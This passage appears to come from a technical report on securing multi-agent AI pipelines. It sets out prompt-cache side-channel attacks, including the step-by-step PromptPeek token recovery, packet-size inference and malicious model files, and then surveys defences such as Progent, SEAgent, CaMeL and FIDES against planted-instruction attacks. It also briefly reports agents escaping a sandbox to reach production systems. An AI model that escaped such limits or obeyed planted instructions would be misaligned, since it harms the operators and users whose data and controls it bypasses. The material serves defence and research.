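A provider can run exactly the model a customer ordered and still leak that customer's text. Providers serve many customers on the same machines, and the methods that make this cheap can let one customer observe traces of another's requests. An attacker can exploit these leaks without planting any text in the victim's agent. A leaked system prompt can also help with a later injection, because an attacker who knows its wording can write a ticket that imitates it.

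### Why customers share a machine

A graphics processor (GPU) must read a model's weights for every token it produces. Doing this for one request at a time would waste most of its capacity, so the server groups requests from different customers into a batch and produces the next token for all of them in one pass.

The server can also avoid repeating work when prompts begin with the same text. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, called key-value (KV) states, which it uses when processing later tokens. They take up roughly a megabyte per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so a 4,000-token prompt needs about four gigabytes. A token's KV states depend only on that token and the text before it, so if two prompts share an opening passage, or prefix, the server can compute its states once, cache them and reuse them.

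Agents benefit greatly from this prompt caching because they resend their whole context with every call. OpenAI calculates that, on most of its recent models, caching reduces the cost of sending the same prefix ten times from 10 times the cost of processing it once to 2.15 times.

### Testing a guess against the cache

A model usually returns its first token sooner when the prompt's prefix is cached. Suppose a rival of the retailer has a text that may be the triage agent's system prompt and wants to check whether it is. If the rival and the retailer share a cache, the rival can send the text with a new ending, do the same with random text of equal length, and compare how long the first token takes to arrive.

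*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) measured such times on one service with 4,096-token prompts. The first token took 428 milliseconds on average for a new prompt and 386 milliseconds when another account had already sent the first 3,891 tokens. If the rival's two replies took 386 and 428 milliseconds, the 42-millisecond gap would suggest that someone had recently sent the suspected prompt.

One comparison is weak evidence because network delays and server load also affect response times. The rival can't simply repeat it, since the first attempt puts the text in the cache and makes later attempts fast too. Even a clear result would show only that some customer sharing the cache had sent the text, not which one. However, many services now report how many input tokens came from the cache, and an attacker who can read that number does not need to time anything.

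An attacker who knows most of a prompt can also guess the rest. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes attackers recovering private fields, such as names and dates, by trying candidates until one matches the cache. If word *i* has *cᵢ* candidates, checking one word at a time takes at most *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ* guesses, instead of the *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ* needed to try every combination. For eight words with four candidates each, that is at most 32 guesses instead of 65,536.

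Everything before the guess must match exactly, so to guess a name in one of the retailer's tickets, the attacker would first need the triage agent's full system prompt and tool descriptions. Coding agents are more exposed because many people use the same published instructions. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 17 public prefixes from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained at least 1,559 tokens that an attacker could reproduce, more than the 1,024-token minimum for caching on OpenAI's recent models.

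### PromptPeek: reading the order of replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues built an attack called PromptPeek that recovers prompts one token at a time. It uses the order in which replies arrive, so it does not need to measure small differences in speed. This works because SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, moves requests with the longest cached prefix to the front of the queue.

Suppose the victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has recovered the first three words. The attack continues as follows:

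1. A model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that end in an unlikely character, then one request for each candidate word, then more dummies. The first dummies keep the server busy so that the rest have to queue.
3. The server caches the dummy text, so the waiting dummies match four cached tokens. The request ending in "an" also matches four, thanks to the victim's prompt, but the wrong candidates match only three and drop to the back of the queue.
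4. The reply to the correct candidate arrives between the two groups of dummies. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts again.

The researchers report average success rates of 99% (including partial recoveries) when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's input, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. In one example, an attacker who knew the template needed 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height from the prompt.

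These tests used simulated users and a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. The attacker guessed words with the same model as the server, which probably reduced wrong guesses. A commercial service spreads requests over many machines and may use a different scheduling rule, so the rates show what SGLang's design allowed but don't measure how exposed customers of large providers were.

### The 2024 audit and what changed

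Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent random prompts of 5,000 tokens from one account, then prompts with the same first 95% from another account. If the provider answered these significantly faster than fresh random prompts, the two accounts shared a cache.

The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the researchers found this sharing in a model that converts text into numbers for searching, not in the chat models they tested. Eight is a minimum, because the timing test missed a cache that DeepSeek openly used.

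Gu and colleagues could not recover other people's prompts in practice, because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. After the researchers contacted providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

OpenAI now states that organisations do not share caches. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that caches are separate between organisations and, except on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, between workspaces within an organisation. Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation states that Azure does not share caches between subscriptions. Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts at any of them.

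### How routers undo the separation

A provider that keeps organisations' caches separate may still treat all of a router's customers as one organisation. When Fahey sent the same tests through OpenRouter's default mode, accounts shared caches at all three providers. The other account's text was found in the cache in every cross-account test at Groq and in 4.8% of them at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key.

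Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but Sun and colleagues still found it the following summer. They sent a long random prompt from one account, the same prompt from a second account, the same prompt again from the first, and an unrelated prompt from the second. On five open-source routers connected to OpenAI, including LiteLLM, the numbers of cached tokens for the four requests, in order, were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, so the second account had read from a cache that the first had filled. The researchers had deliberately given both accounts the same provider key, but none of the five routers assigns customers separate keys by default.

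On OpenRouter itself, Sun and colleagues found sharing for 12 of 28 popular closed models. They found none for one model on the route they tested, got inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for 33.7% of the token volume of all 28, but the share of requests at risk could be smaller because one model can have several routes.

Sun and colleagues also used a commercial router to recover an eight-word secret sent by a second account they controlled. Each word was one of four known options. The test took 258 requests, including controls to rule out matches with the attacker's own earlier guesses. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. They found no reliable way to extract arbitrary text, so confirming a suspected prompt is a more realistic threat than reading an unknown one.

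A router's operator may be unable to give every customer a separate cache. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a router with more customers than that would have to make some share a workspace or obtain more organisations. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request.

OpenAI also accepts a label called a prompt cache key, and recommends using a different one for each customer to help prevent this kind of probing. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, one account found another's text in all three trials when the accounts shared a key, and in none when the router assigned separate keys. The router has to choose the key, because an attacker who can choose it can copy the victim's.

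### What separate caches cost

Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user and expected this to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users' prompts rarely share long prefixes. Long shared prefixes are more common when people use the same template or agent. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found a reuse rate of 7.06% within each user's prompts and 25.49% between users in one collection of chatbot conversations. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

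The paper proposes SafeKV, which shares cached text only if a classifier judges that it isn't sensitive. Zhou and colleagues report that SafeKV stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average and processed up to 2.66 times as much text per second as a server with separate caches. *CachePrune* (2026) applies the idea to smaller pieces of text, so the server can still share the harmless parts of a prompt. Both methods depend on recognising what is sensitive. The retailer's system prompt contains no names or card numbers, so a classifier trained to find personal data might allow the prompt to be shared.

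Sun and colleagues avoid this judgement by sharing only text that the router's operator has registered as public, such as a coding agent's published instructions. Everything after the public text goes into a separate cache for each customer. They estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests at typical cache prices. This split cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything, whereas fully separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much. The gap is large because every request began with a long public prefix. The split would save less on the retailer's own prompts, since other customers do not use them.

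### Reading an encrypted answer by its packet sizes

Someone who can watch a customer's network traffic may learn about an answer without sharing a server or breaking the encryption. Chat services often stream answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides each token's text but not its length. For example, if each packet adds 100 bytes to its token, packets of 104, 107 and 103 bytes contain tokens of 4, 7 and 3 bytes. Many words share a given length, but a long sequence of lengths narrows down the possible sentences.

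Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences back into text. From the encrypted traffic of commercial assistants, the model recovered 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%.

A provider can hide individual token lengths by sending several tokens together, but the total size and timing of the packets still reveal information. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses both to infer a prompt's topic, though not its wording, and the attack also works on services that group tokens. Providers can add random filler to each packet, as OpenAI's streaming interface does. This adds some traffic and hides the packet sizes but not their timing. The retailer could turn streaming off for its triage agent, because nobody needs to watch the summary appear word by word. An observer would then see only the answer's approximate total length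 and how long it took.

### Model files that run code

Some hosts also run models that customers upload, and loading one can run an attacker's code before the model receives a prompt. Many older model files use pickle, the format in which Vertex AI stored agents' code. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can call any available function, including one that runs a system command. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

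On a shared platform, the code may be able to reach other customers. In 2024, the security firm Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face's hosting service and ran commands on the machine that loaded it. The researchers then obtained the server's credentials from the cloud metadata service, which also exposed agents' service accounts in the studies described earlier. The credentials could have given them access to other customers' models. On Replicate, another hosting service, they used a malicious model package to reach a queue that carried several customers' requests, where an attacker could have read prompts and changed answers. Both companies fixed the problems after Wiz reported them.

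Safetensors, a newer file format, prevents the first step because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout. Developers have to convert older files, and some models still come with custom code that the format does not cover. Safetensors also does not protect against harmful behaviour trained into the weights, as in the JFrog experiment.

Hosts that accept other formats can load each customer's model in an isolated worker, such as a separate virtual machine with no cloud credentials and no connection to other customers' queues. Malicious code would still run, but it could reach only the files and requests of the customer who uploaded it. Isolated workers start more slowly, and their hardware sits idle whenever the customer sends no requests.

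## Limiting what each agent may do

The retailer cannot make its agents ignore every planted instruction, but it can limit the damage when one of them obeys. It does this by assuming that an attacker will sometimes control any of its agents, and by enforcing limits in ordinary software, where instructions in a ticket cannot override them.

The principle of least privilege is that each program gets only the permissions its job requires. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define it for agents. For a request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, including tool calls with their arguments and messages to other agents. Any action outside *T*(*q*) is a privilege escalation. In the parcel attack, *T*(*q*) includes the edit to the attacker's own address but not the edit to the victim's. Nobody has a complete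 list of the necessary actions before the work begins, so practical limits only approximate this definition.

These limits are also useful when there is no attacker. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face. AGNTCY argues that permissions tied to an agent instead of its current task leave such paths open. However, as the sandbox escape shows, limits hold only if the agent cannot break the software that enforces them.

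### Six limits and the parcel attack

The parcel attack ended with two database edits, one to the attacker's account and one to the victim's. Most common limits would not have prevented the second edit.

| Limit | In the retailer's pipeline | Effect on the parcel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list for each agent | The triage agent can only read tickets | None, because each agent used its normal tools |
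| Check on tool arguments | The records agent can edit only the account that filed the ticket | Blocks the second edit |
| Short-lived credentials | A token expires after a few minutes | None, because the attack finishes in time |
| Isolated agent teams | The triage agent cannot call the records agent | None, because the orchestrator calls both |
| Network limits | Agents can connect only to listed services | None, because no data leaves |
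| Human approval | An employee confirms each edit | Blocks the second edit if the employee notices the wrong account |

The argument check works only if the software gets the account number from a source the attacker cannot write to. The web form can record which customer was logged in, and code in front of the database can look up that record by ticket number. If the code took the account number from the triage agent's summary instead, the planted paragraph could supply a false one.

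A list of permitted tools prevents a hijacked triage agent from deleting files, although in Paul and Nandy's tests it did not change how often one agent misled another. The service account needs its own limits, as the Vertex AI studies showed, because anyone who steals its credential can bypass that list. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them.

Network limits can protect those credentials too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends sending a client's login-related web requests through an egress proxy, a server that checks outgoing traffic and refuses internal addresses such as the cloud metadata service. The retailer could do the same for tools that fetch web pages. According to the guidance, however, a domain can point to a safe address during the check and an internal one a moment later. A list of permitted domains is also vulnerable because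 a permitted service may forward data elsewhere, a weakness that EchoLeak exploited.

### Authority that only shrinks

When an agent acts for a user, it should be able to do only what the user may do and what somebody has granted for the task. Let *U* be the user's rights and *G* the rights granted for the task. The first agent's effective rights, *E*₁, must satisfy

*E*₁ ⊆ *U* ∩ *G*.

An agent can pass on some or all of its rights but no others, so *E*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *E*ₖ for each later agent in the chain.

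Suppose the retailer's software opens a separate task for each ticket. For a ticket from account 1001, *G* contains the right to read that ticket and the right to change the address on account 1001. The orchestrator receives both, then passes the first to the triage agent and the second to the records agent. If the planted paragraph leads the orchestrator to request a change to account 2002, the database refuses because the change is outside *G*.

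The shrinking rule also prevents an agent from gaining rights by asking a more privileged agent for help. If the triage agent asked the records agent for help directly, its request would carry only the right to read one ticket. But the rule would not stop the parcel attack if *G* were broad, because the attack goes through the orchestrator, which legitimately holds the right to edit addresses. A single task for the whole overnight queue would cover every account with a ticket in it, so an attacker could target anyone else who wrote in that night.

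Some platforms limit an agent only by the rights of the person using it. This works reasonably well for a customer's chatbot session, since a customer can reach only one account. It fails when an administrator opens a poisoned ticket. The administrator may edit every account, so *U* excludes none of them, and without a separate *G* the agent can edit them all too. ServiceNow's agents used an administrator's rights in this way to copy a confidential ticket for an attacker.

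The retailer could also limit the agent to what the ticket's author may do. A customer may change only their own address, so this would block the second edit, whichever customer opened the ticket. The rule is harder to apply to web pages, because their authors usually have no rights in the company's systems. An agent that had read one such page would then be unable to do anything.

### Carrying the limits in a token

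OAuth is the standard behind many screens that ask a user to let an application access their account. An authorization server issues the application a token, and the service that holds the data checks it. An extension called token exchange lets an agent trade its token for another. For the ticket from account 1001, the orchestrator's software would present the employee's token and request a new one for the records agent. The new token would work only at the customer database, cover only the address on account 1001, and expire after five minutes. The extension defines how to make this request, but the authorization server decides whether to grant it, so the retailer must configure it to refuse requests for wider rights.

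AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet, but it gives a sample of what one could contain. The sample token identifies the user, the agent now acting and the agent before it in the chain. It also contains the task's identifier, one permitted action on one service, an expiry time, and the fingerprint of a key that the agent must prove it holds, so a thief with only the token could not use it.

A capability token grants a specific right to whoever holds it. In a design called macaroons, a holder can add restrictions without contacting a server. The database creates the first signature, *s*₀, from the token's identifier and a secret key. Each new restriction *c*ₖ produces a new signature,

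*s*ₖ = HMAC(*s*ₖ₋₁, *c*ₖ),

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a key, here the previous signature. The holder passes on the restrictions and only the latest signature. The database can recalculate the whole chain from its secret key, but the next agent cannot work backwards to remove a restriction.

### What MCP and A2A require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If an MCP server uses it, the client must state which server each token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server calling another service needs a separate token and must not forward the client's. Otherwise, the second service might treat the request as already checked by the first when it was not, and its logs could show the wrong caller.

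These rules prevent a token from working at the wrong server, but they do not reduce an agent's permissions. The specification recommends requesting only the permissions an operation needs. When a client needs more during a session, however, it should request them together with its earlier ones to avoid losing access, so an agent's permissions can grow as it works.

A2A requires agents to check permissions on every operation but lets each one define its own permission model. Since version 1.0, an agent that lacks authority can pause a task and ask for it. A calling agent can then pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, a working draft warns agents not to assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task.

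A2A requests also have no field that names the requested operation. The caller describes the job in ordinary prose, which the receiving agent interprets. If the retailer's orchestrator writes to a delivery company's agent, software between them has no operation name to check against a list of permitted operations. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing rights, because otherwise a hijacked agent could claim rights it does not have.

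### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a policy check between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only when the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

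A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools to read emails and post to Slack. This widens the policy and needs approval.
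3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. This needs no approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

The model that updates the policy might also follow the planted instruction, so a separate program checks its proposals. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one allows. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. An injection therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless an approver accepts the change.

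On the AgentDojo test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without lowering the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three adaptive attacks, including instructions telling the policy model to allow every tool, raised the attack success rate only slightly.

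The researchers approved every proposed widening automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver did not produce these results. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before any untrusted text arrived. This approach works best when the user's request makes clear which actions are necessary. "Clear the overnight queue" does not specify which addresses should change. If the first policy allowed no edits, every address change would need approval, but if it allowed edits to any account, the parcel attack would succeed.

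### SEAgent: rules for the path of information

A check on individual tool calls does not cover where a request came from. Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a system that records each interaction between users, agents, tools and document stores as an arrow in a graph. Someone labels each tool in advance with properties such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results come from unverified outside sources.

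A policy has three parts: a "Goal" (allow, deny or ask the user), a "Path" that describes a route through the graph, and a "Rule" that sets conditions on the labels along that route. One policy denies any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external data to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another stops an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, even through other agents. In the paper's case study, a browser agent installed from an outside source asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent detects this path and blocks the action.

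SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.14% to 0% on AgentDojo, and to 0% on InjecAgent, another test of indirect injection. This is largely because its policies forbid the flows that the attacks require, so the result depends on accurate labels. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them.

It is harder to judge how much SEAgent disrupts legitimate work. On a separate set of everyday tool tasks, it raised no false alarms when a task used one or two tools, and two false alarms (5.13%) when a task used three or more. Both occurred after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that would also give attackers a way in. The larger multi-agent test was run with policy enforcement off, so it could not measure false alarms between agents.

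The retailer would have more trouble with false alarms, because every address change starts with a ticket from outside. SEAgent's standard policy would block the parcel attack, but it would also block every honest customer's request. If the retailer changed the policy from "deny" to "ask", an employee would have to judge each change.

When a rule is missing, Progent blocks the call, so a legitimate task may stop and someone is likely to notice. SEAgent allows the call, so an attack may go through unnoticed.

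### When the reviewing agent is already compromised

Some pipelines have one agent review an action before another carries it out. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the reviewer cannot be trusted. Their September study used four agents (a Supervisor, Researcher, Validator and Executor), a database of email records, and 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

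In the main attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. Without further checks, the Executor carried out all the unsafe tasks. It carried out none, even with the Validator still compromised, once it required a signed token that was valid once and for one task and separately compared the action with a written policy.

The researchers then tested each check separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, because it limits which actions are allowed regardless of who approved them. The token alone stopped none, because the attacker could sign a valid one. The token might be harder to get past without the key, but the study did not test this.

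The perfect score calls for some caution because, in most runs, the policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. A handwritten list of permitted actions and resources did equally well, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks. The researchers also compared the two checks on only one run of the 60 tasks. For the retailer, a rule that lets the records agent edit addresses would still allow the parcel attack, so the policy must also specify the account.

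The study also tested a fake approval hidden in a retrieved document. No unsafe action followed, even without the added checks, because the Validator became stricter. But it also rejected 49.1% of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed claims of approval before review reduced this to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's checks stopped them.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

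An agent can leak an access key only if it can read the key. A credential vault stores keys outside the agent's environment. The model chooses a connector, such as "GitHub", and separate software adds the key to requests sent to GitHub's address. Anyone who reads the model's context, including a router's operator, sees the connector's name but not the key.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in the agent's sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers found no key in the sandbox's environment variables or in the 12 common storage locations they checked. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and none returned a key. All 16 security checks passed, but the researchers call the sample small and did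 not test redirects, which might carry a key to another address.

A separate connector failed because it sent its key in the wrong part of the request. No key leaked, but the failure shows that storing keys in a vault does not ensure each connector is set up correctly.

A vault stops an attacker from stealing a key, but a hijacked agent can still use the connector. The researchers rated the danger from connectors with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it, based on their own judgement rather than measurement. In the parcel attack, a vault would have supplied the database credential for both edits.

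### Writing the rules

The broadest objection to these limits is that an attacker can misuse a permitted tool. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another, and they removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing. Progent also does not check the text of an agent's answer, so a false summary can still mislead whoever reads it.

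More precise rules reduce this problem but take more work to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that malicious tool results could loosen the rules during updates. The solver check prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses bad changes. As for human mistakes, Shi and colleagues show that a model can write most rules, although handwritten rules worked better where they tried them. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks.

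The retailer could start by writing rules for actions that are damaging or hard to undo, such as changing an address, issuing a refund or emailing customer data. For address changes, the rule that the account must match the ticket's sender is short and rarely needs updating. Someone with a good reason to change another person's address, such as a carer, could ask an employee to do it.

### Whether people read what they approve

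People who see too many approval requests may accept them without reading them. Some turn approval off altogether. It was off in most of the coding sessions in the decoy-router experiment, though those users had ended up on unofficial routers and may be less careful than most.

One response is to ask for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. No attacks succeeded with a careful approver, who refused unlimited payments and unfamiliar recipients, while 1.0% succeeded with a careless approver. Both approvers were simulated, so the results do not show how often real employees would catch a bad request or how well their attention would hold up over a long shift.

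AGNTCY's approval notice shows the calling agent, the receiving agent and the tool. In the parcel attack, all three would be the same for the legitimate edit and the malicious one, so even an attentive employee could not tell the two edits apart. The notice would also need to show the account being edited and the account that filed the ticket, both taken from the retailer's own records.

SEAgent lets users choose "Always allow this pattern", which permanently exempts that path. An employee who chose it for one legitimate address change would probably also allow the next parcel attack, since both follow the same path from ticket to database. The retailer could avoid most of these prompts by letting software approve edits where the two accounts match and asking an employee only about the rest.

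## Keeping untrusted data away from an agent's decisions

The rule that an address change must match the ticket's sender works because the retailer's software tracks where the sender's account number came from. Information-flow control extends this tracking to every value an agent handles. Software labels each value with its source and who may read it, carries the labels to anything derived from that value, and checks them before each action. The software has to keep the labels outside the model because, as Zhou and colleagues found, nothing inside the context can enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

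### How labels spread

In a design from Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

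Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise two emails and send the summary to the manager. The employee and the manager may read both emails. One is trusted, and the colleague who wrote it may also read it. The other is untrusted, and the supplier who wrote it may also read it. The summary draws on both emails, so it is untrusted, and only the employee and the manager may read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy for tools that send data out. The software allows a call if the decision to make it rests only on trusted data, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data being sent. The model has read the supplier's email, so its decision to send the summary counts as untrusted, but the call still goes through because the manager is allowed to read the summary. If the supplier's email also contains a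 planted instruction to forward the colleague's email to an outside address, that call fails both tests, and the software blocks it even if the instruction persuades the model.

Tools that change something, such as a payment tool, can run only if the decision to use them is trusted. A simple version of the scheme is therefore very restrictive, because once the model reads one untrusted email, the software must treat everything the model then decides as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed in the absence of an attack fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

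### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

In 2023, Willison suggested splitting an agent between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025, combines this split with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For a single change of address at the retailer, the steps would be:

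1. A privileged model reads the trusted request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the ticket, has the new address extracted from it, and updates the account that filed it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the ticket in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an address in a fixed format.
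4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to derived values. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the record and allows or denies the call.

The parcel attack fails because the program contains only one edit, which is to the sender's own account. The planted paragraph can make the quarantined model return a wrong address, but it cannot add a second edit. A request like "Clear the overnight queue" is harder to handle this way, because the privileged model would have to write a branch for every kind of ticket before seeing any of them.

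Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models. They adapted AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings (office work, banking, Slack and travel). They divided each setting's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator, then ran 949 tasks for each model and defence with attacks planted in the results that tools returned. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-4.1 improved most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks are too weak to show what the defence adds to the strongest models. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because the design does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

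That construction also makes the agent less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent saw any data, and the need for another step became clear only later. All these runs had CaMeL's data policies switched off, and switching them on could block more legitimate work. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

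### When data turns into a request

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the pipeline. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address too.

The attack did not change the programs that the database agent and the orchestrator ran. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests used it. The retailer's pipeline would have the same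 weakness if its orchestrator pasted the triage agent's summary into a message to the records agent.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, has each agent send the next an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of variables, which that model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels. No attack succeeded in the 949 runs for any model, and the average share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points with this change.

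The implementation still has a gap inherited from CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a ticket mentions a refund. If the ticket doesn't mention one, the variable stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the ticket doesn't mention a refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss such dependencies.

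CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, checks the program before it runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a job can fail near the end after many model calls. CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths and uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to find any path that breaks a rule. One rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

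### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each action after seeing the previous result. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, or read it, which tightens the limits on what the planner may do next.

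FIDES also lets the planner get limited information from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The planner reads only a yes or no from a quarantined model, which a policy can allow because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. A malicious email could still add a false meeting to the calendar.

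Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The benefit of FIDES over simple label checks is that the agent remains more useful, as the completion rates without attacks show:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
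| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. The gap was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. The tests left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they do not show how well that mechanism works.

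Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, object that such comparisons are unfair to label-based defences. They argue that in practice companies require a person to approve an unprotected agent's important actions, whereas labels show which actions can go ahead without approval. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten actions, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES on AgentDojo, but this count assumes that the person approves every request. Endorsement also carries a risk, because a user who doesn't notice a planted eleventh item in the email authorises that item too.

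### Six design patterns

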